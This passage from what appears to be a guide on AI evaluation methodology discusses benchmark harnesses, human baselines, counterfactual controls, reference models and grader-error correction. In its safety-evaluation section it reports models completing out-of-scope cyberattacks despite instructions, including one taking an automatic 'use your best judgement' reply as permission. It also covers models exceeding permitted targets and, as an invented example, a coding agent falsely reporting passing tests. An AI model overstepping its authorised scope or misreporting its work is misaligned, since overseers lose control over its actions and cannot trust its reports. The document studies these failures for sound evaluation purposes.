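| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

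Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Because the score is squared, the 37-point gap between the best results doesn't necessarily mean that Astra failed many games with the Standard harness. A model that finished every level but needed 26% more actions than the human reference would also score about 63%.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But TNW notes that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, so 37 of the apparent 92 points came from the change of harness. The remaining 55 points are still a very large improvement.

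Even the like-for-like comparison may not be quite equal. ARC Prize's testing policy limits a run to $10,000, but all twelve of Astra's runs cost more. If Sol had to stay within the limit, part of the 55 points could reflect Astra's larger budget. ARC Prize also uses a single run for each result, so we can't tell whether Astra does worse at low effort than with no reasoning or whether that result was chance.

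Sol also does much better with the settings OpenAI recommends. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between actions and turned on compaction. The official harness at the time discarded the reasoning after each action, so Sol had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

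The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But Opus 5's score came from the Semi-Private games and the official harness, so both the games and the settings differ. It's hard to guess which model the difference in games favors. ARC Prize expects the public games to be harder, but with the official harness Sol scored higher on them (13.3%) than on the Semi-Private ones (7.8%).

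### Identical settings or the best settings for each system

ARC Prize argues that a shared, minimal interface allows a consistent comparison between providers, and that a truly general AI should manage with it. Identical settings also keep the work of the harness's designers out of the score. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a harness with as much human knowledge built in as possible. It scored 95.3% on the public games, which mostly reflects what its designers knew.

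OpenAI replies that no benchmark measures a model in isolation. It trains its models to keep their reasoning during a long task, and its products work that way, so a harness that discards this reasoning is testing a system that few people use. Identical settings can also suit one model better than another. According to The Decoder, part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had connected to Sol through an older interface without features that Anthropic's interface already offered. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but any paying developer can use the same settings to check the result.

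As a compromise, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, has proposed allowing general-purpose settings that a provider offers to all its customers, but barring harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of it. He would let providers use different settings, even if these are unequal, as long as the settings and costs are clear. ARC Prize now reports results from the two harnesses separately.

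This rule still allows unequal effort. One provider may have spent years on context management while another relies on outside developers. TNW reports that Opus 5 cleared every level of ARC-AGI-3 with a harness Nvidia built, while its official score is 30.2%. It's unclear whether Chollet's rule would allow this harness, because we don't know whether Nvidia designed it for the benchmark. Either way, the gap between Astra's 99.9% and Opus 5's 30.2% is not evidence that Opus 5 can't do the task.

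Some evaluators test the products people can buy. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* describes GDPx, a November 2026 test by the research firm SemiAnalysis that uses long professional tasks from 11 fields. Where possible, each model ran in its developer's own agent software. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 12% of the tasks at $51.41 per task, Gemini 4 Carbon 10.9% at $16.29, and Astra 9.6% at $53.99. Dividing cost by success rate gives about $428, $149 and $562 per completed task, so a buyer who cares about cost might well prefer Gemini, even though it completed slightly fewer tasks than Claude.

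The GDPx ranking is less informative about ability. SemiAnalysis says that safety filters held back Opus 5.5 and Astra, and Astra moves into first place when the ranking excludes cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Like refusals, the filters should count in a comparison of products but not in a test of what the models can do.

| Claim | Settings that support it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model A does better than model B under the same conditions | Identical harness, tools and budget | Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8% |
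| Product A is a better purchase than product B | Each product as sold, with its cost | GDPx |
| No current system can do this task | The best settings found for each system, after a serious search | Sol's 7.8% would have been poor evidence |
| This harness or setting improves results | One model on the same items, with and without it | Sol's rise from 13.3% to 38.3% |
| A new method is better than an old one | Equal search budgets and separate test items | The simple recommenders with 35 trials each |

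An evaluator who can't run both designs for every system could run all the systems with identical settings, then rerun the leading few with the best general-purpose settings for each. If their order stays the same, the claim holds under either design. If it changes, the evaluator should name the settings in the claim, as in "A beats B with the Standard harness".

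## Choosing and measuring human baselines

A claim that an AI system is "better than humans" needs a human score to support it, but *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmark papers, found a human score in only 146 papers and none in 305.

Many existing human baselines are poor. Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed them in a 2025 position paper. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which Wei also worked on, summarises the faults that such reviews found, including small or convenience samples, people and models answering different items, and scores without any measure of uncertainty. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers about AI capabilities, draws on the 2025 review to judge whether readers can interpret a claim. If a task calls for a human baseline and the paper gives none, the audit counts the claim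 as not fully interpretable, however well the paper describes its prompts and settings.

The evaluator's choices about the human baseline can change whether an AI system appears to do better or worse than people. The scores in this table are invented and assume an AI system that gets 70% on a 100-item test.

| Human baseline | Human score | AI score on the same items | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
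| General adults, average | 48% | 70% | AI |
| General adults, best of 20 | 76% | 70% | People |
| Specialists, average, ten minutes per item | 66% | 70% | AI |
| Specialists, average, an hour per item | 75% | 70% | People |
| Five specialists' majority vote, ten minutes per item | 77% | 70% | People |
| Specialists, average, ten minutes per item, easiest 40 items | 82% | 88% | AI |

The last row also shows why the AI and the human baseline need to be scored on the same items. The AI outscored the specialists on the 40 items they answered, but comparing their 82% on those items with the AI's 70% on the full test would put the specialists ahead.

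### Which people

The right population for a human baseline depends on the claim being tested. Someone who wants to know whether an AI system can replace tax advisers needs scores from working tax advisers. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) is about general human ability, so it proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, a forum post, adds human scores to the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates that the best models passed average people on technical and scientific benchmarks in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. The date when AI overtook humans therefore depends on which group is used as the baseline.

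GPQA tested both experts in each question's subject and skilled people from other fields. If the outsiders had done as well as the experts, a high score would be little evidence of specialist knowledge. Romero and colleagues report that experts average about 70% on GPQA Diamond and leading models 85–88%. These scores are evidence that the models answer these questions better than the average expert, but not that they are better at the experts' jobs.

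Recruitment can unintentionally change which population a human baseline represents. *PICon* (2026), a test of whether AI personas give consistent answers, recruited its human participants by snowball sampling, in which participants bring in people they know. The sample leaned towards Koreans in their twenties to forties.

Screening can also change whom a human baseline represents. *GAIN* (2026), which tests when models follow, break or escalate imperfect rules, recruited people aged 23 or over with work experience. It included dummy scenarios that told people which action to select, to catch anyone who wasn't reading. Such checks remove careless answers, but dropping people because they scored badly on the test itself would turn an average baseline into a baseline of good performers. The evaluator should therefore set the screening rule before seeing any scores.

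### How many people, and under what conditions

Scores vary more between people than between runs of one model, so a handful of participants gives only a rough average. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval around the average is about ±6.6 points with 20 people and ±3.7 with 63. Narrowing it to ±2 requires about 216 people. Giving each person more items doesn't remove this error, because it comes from which people were sampled.

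*PICon* used a different rule, recruiting in five waves and stopping at 63 people, when the average had stabilised. The researchers compared the pool after each wave with the pool before it, but in the last comparison 53 of the 63 people were in both pools, so the average was unlikely to change much. It is safer to choose the sample size based on the precision needed, although a larger sample would not remove the selection bias of snowball sampling.

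Pay affects effort and strategy. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of studies in which people make decisions with AI, distinguishes payment for completing the study, for performing well and for luck, such as a prize draw. Payment for performance is the most common, but it can have side effects. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) tested people on visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Participants received $115–150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every task they solved, which gave them a reason to skip hard puzzles and try easier ones. The researchers counted a puzzle as attempted if someone viewed it for more than five seconds, so skipping it after that lowered the human average as much as a wrong answer.

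Tools also change what the baseline measures. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), in which an AI agent builds other agents, had two people attempt each task with a soft limit of four hours and access to Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. Their scores measure what people achieve with an AI assistant, which is a suitable baseline for a company whose staff already have one, but not what people can do alone. Measuring how much the assistant helped would take a controlled trial. If the rules forbid AI, the evaluator has to enforce them, especially with online workers.

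*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving people and AI the same instructions, examples, response format and tools. Some differences are harmless. In *GAIN*, people clicked buttons while models had to produce structured text, which spared people a formatting task unrelated to the decision.

### The average, the best and the group

An average describes a typical participant, the best score describes the most able or luckiest one, and a combined score describes a group. All three can come from the same data. In *AppSci-Bench*, the agent trailed the stronger of the two people on most tasks, but when the comparison included both people, neither they nor the agent were consistently ahead.

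ARC-AGI-2's human results can look contradictory. The 407 participants made 13,405 attempts at test items and solved 62%, yet every task in the finished benchmark was solved by at least two people, because Chollet and colleagues discarded the tasks that fewer than two people had solved. On the remaining tasks, people solved 66% of the items they attempted, or 75% of attempts when the researchers aggregated the results by task.

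The human baseline also depends on how many people try each task. If each person has a 66% chance of solving a task, the chance that at least two succeed is 73% with three people and over 99.9% with ten. Between two and ten people attempted each ARC-AGI-2 task. A model that scores 80% does better than the average participant but worse than the group, whose score is 100% by design.

Filtering also inflates the human average if the evaluator calculates it from the same people whose results were used to filter the items. Suppose everyone has a 60% chance of solving each item in a large set. Three people attempt each item, and the evaluator keeps those that at least two of them solve. The three people's average score on the remaining items will be about 78%, but a new group would still score 60%. To get an unbiased average, the evaluator has to test new participants on the filtered items.

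The share of tasks that at least one person solves rises with the size of the group. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two testers scored 97% and 98% individually on the original ARC-AGI, and 100% together. In *H-ARC* (2024), about ten random online participants tried each public task, with three attempts each, and 98.8% of tasks were solved by at least one of them. Comparing that figure with a single model run would be unfair to the model. A closer match is the share of tasks that at least one of ten runs solves.

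Voting usually raises a group's score by less. If seven experts each had an independent 70% chance on every GPQA Diamond question, their majority vote would be right 87% of the time, about as often as the leading models. Real experts probably struggle with some of the same questions, which would lower that figure. Still, a model that beats the average expert by 15 points may do no better than a small panel.

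The best individual's score is partly luck, as is the score of the best of several prompts. One remedy is to test that person again on new items. Another is to move each person's estimated score towards the group average, more strongly when there is less data on that person.

### Persuaders and alignment researchers

Two 2026 studies made very different choices about their human experts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), mainly from UK AISI and the University of Oxford, had AI systems and several groups of people try to change strangers' opinions on British policy questions. The last column gives the average change in agreement, on a 100-point scale, beyond the change after a neutral chat.

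| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Hourly pay, before bonuses | Change in opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | £12 | 4.7 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice | £24 | 7.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues sent a week ahead | £140 | 6.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 of practice | £30 | 8.3 points |
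| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 43 | About 16 hours of paid preparation and 7 of practice, in total | £30 | 9.7 points |

AI's effect was 4.1 to 8.2 points larger than each group's. Including groups beyond the general public answers much of the reasonable objection that trained persuaders would beat AI. The researchers also estimated an effect for every persuader in the first two studies, adjusted for luck, and the best persuader's effect was still 4 points smaller than AI's.

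The conditions affected the result more than the choice of experts did. AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. The unrestricted result is the relevant one for a campaign that wants to know what AI can do in text chats, but the restricted result is better evidence on whether AI argues more persuasively for the same number of words.

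In a separate experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus after talking to AI or a canvasser. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence, hence the claim that AI was more than three times as effective. The interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the ratio is uncertain. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity, but they may not perform at their best in a text chat with a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues limit their conclusion to text conversations and note that experienced salespeople or politicians might do better.

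Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, drew their human baseline from a narrower group. Their AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, designed ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. For comparison, 28 researchers proposed 30 training methods. Each researcher had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the ten problems. They chose the problems they felt most able to fix, and their methods covered seven of the ten.

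On all seven problems, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and never saw how it performed. The agents tested roughly 150 methods per problem and could learn from each result, while the researchers supplied about four ideas. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, and they note that taking the best of 150 noisy scores overstates the agents' performance.

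The scoring made the lack of feedback an even greater disadvantage for the human ideas. A method scored zero if it failed to improve even one of the three to five benchmarks for its problem, or if it damaged the model's general abilities. On three of the seven problems every human idea scored zero, and some of those might have needed only a small correction. The study is good evidence that a long automated search beats a few untested expert ideas. Testing whether the agents are better researchers would require letting people run experiments too, or comparing the human ideas with the agents' first attempts.

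### Completion times as a baseline

Some evaluations measure how long people take to complete tasks instead of how often they succeed. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, uses these times to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure. The people METR times are skilled professionals in fields such as software engineering and machine learning, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

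Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the calculation fits a curve predicting a model's success on a task from the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. The horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. An error in the human times therefore moves the horizon even if the model's results stay the same.

By January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the other 26. In a simplified example, a model passes 80% of one-hour tasks and 40% of tasks estimated to take eight hours.

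1. Its log-odds of success are 1.386 at one hour and −0.405 at eight hours.
2. Eight hours is three doublings of one hour, so the log-odds fall by 0.597 per doubling.
3. They reach zero after 1.386/0.597, or 2.32, doublings, which gives a horizon of 5.0 hours.

The same results give a horizon of 2.9 hours if the long tasks really take four hours, and 8.5 hours if they take 16.

Such errors matter most for the strongest models. GPT-4o has a horizon of about six minutes, so it would fail nearly all of the long tasks whether they took people 8 hours or 16. If the estimates are generally too long, they inflate the horizons of recent models but not of old ones, and progress looks faster than it was. METR's published intervals don't cover this error, because METR calculates them by resampling tasks and runs while keeping the human times fixed. Even without it, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs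 from 170 to 729 minutes. An evaluator could time people on a random sample of the estimated tasks, or recalculate the horizon with the estimates halved and doubled.

Measured times also have problems. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, objects that METR uses times only from people who succeeded. If three people finish a task in 2, 4 and 8 hours, their geometric mean is 4 hours. If a fourth person gave up but would have finished in 16 hours, the geometric mean for all four would be 5.7 hours. Leaving out slower people makes tasks look shorter, which lowers the models' horizons relative to an average professional.

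*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* suggests comparing the success rates of models and people at each task length. That measure depends heavily on how hard the people tried. A comment on the post says that the time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 drops to 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks. The predicted date for models to reach human level moves much less, from early to late 2026.

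### When competent people fail an item

Human answers can also help check the implementation, because an item that competent people fail may be faulty. This evidence is weaker when more of the sound items are very hard. Suppose 5% of items are faulty, and experts fail 90% of the time on those and 20% of the time on sound items. If three experts all fail an item, the chance that it is faulty rises from 5% to 83%. But if 5% of the sound items are so hard that experts also fail them 90% of the time, the chance is only about 47%.

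When most experts choose the same option and it is marked wrong, the most likely explanation is an error in the reference answer. When their answers are scattered, the question may be ambiguous or just difficult, and the evaluator can ask the experts how they interpreted it.

Sometimes the choice of participants lowers the human score. *ARCANA* (2026) tested people on 200 analogy tasks, with six people per task. They averaged 69%, and at least two people solved each of 192 tasks. If all the tasks were equally difficult, chance would leave only two or three with fewer than two solvers, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the remaining eight. One of the eight involved Kepler's second law of planetary motion. Only one of its six participants knew the law, and that person solved the task. The researchers kept all eight tasks because removing them would have limited the test to what these participants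 happened to know.

Scoring people's work the same way as the AI's can also reveal harness faults. In *AppSci-Bench*, participants could first check that their submission connected properly to the test system, so that a connection error wouldn't count as a lack of skill. The people who check the items should not also supply the baseline, because filtering inflates their average. *GAIN* used three annotators to check the scenarios and a separate group of workers, seven per scenario, for the baseline.

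### When experts are scarce or expensive

A small expert baseline is most useful when the experts answer a random sample of the items, because experts who choose their own questions will probably pick ones they find easy. It's also better to have six experts answer ten items each than one expert answer all 60, because a single expert may be unusually good or bad. If the AI and the experts get different results on 30% of the 60 items, the 95% interval around the difference in scores is about ±14 points, so a sample of this size can show only large gaps.

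A baseline of skilled non-experts can show that an AI is below expert level, but not that it has reached that level. If the non-experts outscore the AI on a test that experts find easier, experts would outscore it too.

Existing human data may be another option. Romero and colleagues give a language model a known group's results on a question and a description of the group, then ask it to estimate how the world population would do. Their best prompts gave small errors on groups with known results. These estimates could help to place a benchmark on a rough scale, but they shouldn't be the basis for a claim that AI beats people, because they are another AI system's guesses.

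A reader can judge a small or unusual baseline only if the evaluator describes it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state who took part, how they recruited them, how they got them to perform well, what they scored, and how the human test differed from the AI's. It asks developers with no human baseline to explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical and to offer another comparison.

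## Choosing controls and earlier models for safety evaluations

Suppose one novice in twenty completes a dangerous laboratory procedure with an AI system's help. That is alarming if almost nobody could do it without the AI, but much less so if one in twenty could do it with a search engine. A safety result therefore needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the factor being tested. Evaluators use three kinds of counterfactual, each to answer a different question.

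| Counterfactual | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People without the AI | How much does AI add to what people can do? | Whether a newer model would add more |
| An earlier model in the same test | Has the new model become more dangerous? | Whether the earlier model was safe enough |
| The same model in a matched condition without the suspected cause | What brings the behaviour about? | How often that cause occurs in real use |

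### A trial with nine successes

The largest public trial of AI help in a biology laboratory shows how hard it can be to compare people who have that help with people who don't. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading models of summer 2025, with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 people had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

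The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) did so, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, at 7.8%. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

The interval is so wide because so few people succeeded. If a of n₁ people succeed in one group and b of n₂ in the other, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

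√(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂)

With four and five successes this is 0.65, so the interval extends a factor of about 3.6 above and below the estimate. Hong and colleagues used a more exact method, which gives a slightly narrower interval. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. If 14 people in each group had succeeded, which is close to the planned rate for the controls, the factor would have been just under 2, and the trial could have excluded a doubling of the success rate.

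Cell culture, one of the three core tasks, was much easier: 55.3% of the internet group and 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, a ratio of 1.25. The same formula gives an interval of 0.97 to 1.60. So with the same participants, the trial excludes a doubling of the success rate on this easier task but not on the full sequence.

With five successes among the controls, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result, more than two and a half times the control rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Showing that AI does not double the success rate would take even more people. If AI had no effect, an evaluator would need about 460 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling if 6.6% of controls succeed, and about 140 if 18.8% do. A larger pilot can show whether a task is too hard for the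 planned sample. Measuring an easier intermediate step would also produce more successes, but would give weaker evidence about the complete procedure.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of any benefit. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps. This is reasonable evidence of a modest benefit, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people finished the complete sequence, and much of the information comes from the other tasks.

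Hong and colleagues conclude that the models did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex procedures. Whether the data support this depends on what counts as substantial, since both intervals include an increase of 2.5 times. As with the tolerance for a reproduced score, an evaluator should set the largest acceptable increase before the trial and then check whether the interval excludes it. The result also doesn't estimate the worst case. Newer models may help more, and more skilful users might have benefited more, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image.

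### AI in the control group

An internet-only group is difficult to maintain when search engines put AI-written summaries above their results. Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI and 20% with it. If 30% of the controls get the full benefit of AI from their search engine, 13% of the control group will succeed. The measured ratio of success rates will then be 1.5 instead of 2, which will make AI look safer than it is.

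Hong and colleagues blocked AI summaries and chatbots on the study's devices and network. Even so, four of the 76 controls said they had used AI to help with the study, in at most a quarter of their sessions, or little more than 1% of the group's sessions. Excluding them did not change any conclusion, but these figures rely on people admitting that they broke the rules. Controls could use AI far more in a trial where participants work at home on their own devices, so the evaluator should log searches as well as ask participants about their AI use.

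Ordinary search with its AI summaries can also be the right control if the evaluator chooses it deliberately. This control measures what a new chatbot adds to the tools everyone already has, whereas blocking all AI measures what AI adds in total. As search engines improve, the chatbot's added effect could shrink to nothing while the total effect of AI keeps growing.

### What an earlier model adds

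Human trials take months, so evaluators more often compare a new model with its predecessor. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a test that UK AISI ran in a simulation before Astra's release. UK AISI gave the models a security task with a limited scope and counted how often they completed an attack on software outside that scope. Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

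Including older models helps test whether the environment pushes any capable model into attacking. Sol's 6.3% makes that unlikely to be the whole explanation. The comparison also uses the same grader and simulation for both models, so faults that affect both equally can't account for the gap.

The size of the gap is less certain. The percentages would fit 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol, with 48 runs per model. If those are the counts, the 95% interval for the ratio of 4.7 would run from about 1.4 to 15, and GPT-5.5's zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to 6%. The data would then show that Astra attacks more often than Sol, but would not clearly show that Sol attacks more often than GPT-5.5.

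The comparison also doesn't show what caused the gap. Completing an attack takes both willingness and skill, and Astra may have more of either. Astra also often asked for permission and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so part of the gap may come from this reply. The rates don't carry over to real use, because UK AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity and the models may have detected that they were in a simulation.

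OpenAI's own tests rank the same two models in the opposite order. OpenAI gave them difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the permitted targets. Without production safeguards, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. In OpenAI's simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI has an interest in showing improvement, and it designed the first test around lessons from an earlier incident, which may also have shaped Astra's training. Both sets of results could still be accurate, because a model can improve on the failures its developer has learned to look for and get worse in another setting. A claim that a model is safer than its predecessor should therefore name the test it is based on.

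An earlier model can also show whether a fault in the test explains a high score. In *Zero Energy*, a simulated company network with strong defences, the models UK AISI tested had to take control of a protected part of the network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the earlier model, Sol, never succeeded. A set-up error had given the models more access at the start than UK AISI intended. If Sol had the same access, the error alone can't explain why the newer models succeeded. The error still matters for claims about how they would do against a correctly configured network.

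Evaluators should also check that an earlier model didn't fail because its time or compute budget was too small. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 per success, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A 24-hour limit would have made most GPT-6 Astra runs look like failures, and GPT-6.2 Astra would have seemed far more capable by comparison. UK AISI has found that raising compute limits changes both the scores and how fast frontier models appear to improve.

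### Small rises that add up

Comparing each model only with the release before it can hide a large change. In an invented example, a model shows a dangerous behaviour in 2% of runs, and each of the next five releases shows it 1.3 times as often as the one before, so the fifth shows it in about 7.4% of runs.

| Release | Rate | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|
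| First | 2.0% | – | – |
| Second | 2.6% | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| Third | 3.4% | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| Fourth | 4.4% | 1.3 times | 2.2 times |
| Fifth | 5.7% | 1.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Sixth | 7.4% | 1.3 times | 3.7 times |

A developer who accepts any release whose rate is less than 1.5 times the previous one's would approve every release. Significance tests between consecutive releases would not catch the increase either. With 1,000 runs per model, the rise from 2.0% to 2.6% is about 0.9 standard errors, and the last rise, from 5.7% to 7.4%, is only about 1.5. The developer could truthfully report "no significant increase" five times in a row, although the total rise from 2.0% to 7.4% is almost six standard errors.

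The remedy is to keep one early model as a fixed reference and run it beside every new release. An open model is safest, because its developer can't withdraw it. If the developer is about to retire a hosted reference model, the evaluator can run it alongside its replacement to link the two series of results. Each link adds random error, so fewer are better. The evaluator should also rerun the fixed reference whenever the environment or grader changes.

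### How CAISI chooses reference models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's NIST, publishes evaluations of models from Chinese developers. Its choice of reference depends on the question.

CAISI compares the models it evaluates with leading US models to measure how far they are from the frontier. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* lists GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 as the references in CAISI's 2025 evaluation of three DeepSeek models. For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI added DeepSeek V3.1, which it had already tested, to the US models. This comparison showed how far Chinese developers had moved, and CAISI found that Kimi was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

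Later evaluations compare a model with the trend in US models instead of with a single release, so the result depends less on one model's particular strengths. CAISI fits a single ability scale to many benchmarks, much as Epoch AI does, and finds when US models reached the evaluated model's level. By this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in April 2026, with ability close to GPT-5's. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, it was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, and it first reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA Diamond score to rule out errors in its set-up. The two estimates are therefore more likely to differ because of the choice of benchmarks than because CAISI ran the model badly.

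The trend's reliability depends on the data behind each point. CAISI warns that its estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability has a wider interval than the others because it comes from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

To compare costs, CAISI wanted a US model similar in ability to DeepSeek V4 Pro. It removed models that did significantly worse than DeepSeek on public benchmarks and those that cost significantly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini was left, and DeepSeek was cheaper than it on five of seven benchmarks. A written rule prevents an evaluator from picking a convenient comparison model. But filtering by price per token may exclude a model that costs less per task because it uses far fewer tokens, so filtering by cost per task would have been fairer.

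A model can match an earlier one in ability without being as safe, so an evaluation may need separate reference models for ability and safeguards. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar in ability to GPT-5.2 overall and to Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, but its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the US reference models. It did seem more resistant to some attacks than other Chinese open models. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computers can also get around its safeguards.

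### The same model without the suspected cause

To find out why a model misbehaves, the evaluator runs the same model on control prompts that match the test prompts in everything except the suspected cause. Comparing the model with unaided people or with an earlier model can't show the cause.

Suppose an evaluator suspects that deadline pressure makes a coding agent falsely report that its tests passed. The agent does this in 18 of 200 runs (9%) with an urgent deadline and in 12 of 200 runs (6%) of the same tasks without one. Only the 3-point difference can be due to the pressure, and its 95% interval runs from about −2 to 8 points. Reporting the 9% alone would attribute the whole rate to the deadline, even though the agent makes false reports at two-thirds of that rate without it.

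The prompt with the deadline and its control should have similar length, detail and tone. UK AISI's research on sycophancy found that the phrasing of a user's message affects how much a model flatters, so a difference in wording can itself change the result. A third version with an irrelevant sentence in place of the deadline helps check for this. If it also raises the rate of the measured behaviour, the pressure is probably not the cause. Both prompts should also look equally realistic, or the model may behave better in one because it recognises a test.

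UK AISI did something similar in its test of Astra by rewriting the instructions to clarify which parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed out-of-scope attacks. Unclear instructions may therefore explain some of the 29.2%, but they can't explain all of it.

### Correcting for grader error

A grader that reads thousands of transcripts will flag some in which nothing went wrong. When the behaviour is rare, these false positives can outnumber the real cases. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction from medical testing:

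true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is the share of clean transcripts that the grader flags, and sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags. If the grader flags 3% of all transcripts and has a 2% false-positive rate and 80% sensitivity, the corrected rate is (0.03 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or about 1.3%.

In 1,000 transcripts, about 13 would contain the behaviour. The grader would catch ten of them and miss three. It would also flag 20 of the 987 clean transcripts, so two thirds of its 30 flags would be wrong.

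To measure both the false-positive and false-negative rates, the evaluator needs transcripts with reliable human labels, including both positives and negatives. If the behaviour is impossible in the control condition, every flag there is an error, so control prompts can be used to measure the false-positive rate directly.

When the behaviour is rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If the false-positive rate were 1% instead of 2%, the corrected rate would be 2.5%, and if it were 3%, the corrected rate would be zero. Four false positives in 200 clean transcripts give an estimate of 2%, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 5.0%. The true rate of the behaviour could then be anything from zero to 2.8%, even before allowing for sampling error in the observed rate of 3%. With 40 false positives in 2,000 clean transcripts, the range narrows to between 0.4% and 1.9%.

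Sensitivity matters much less here. Under Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the most efficient labelled set for this example has about 27 clean transcripts for every one that shows the behaviour. This is convenient because clean transcripts are easy to find, but with very few positives the evaluator would still be unsure whether the grader recognises all forms of the behaviour.

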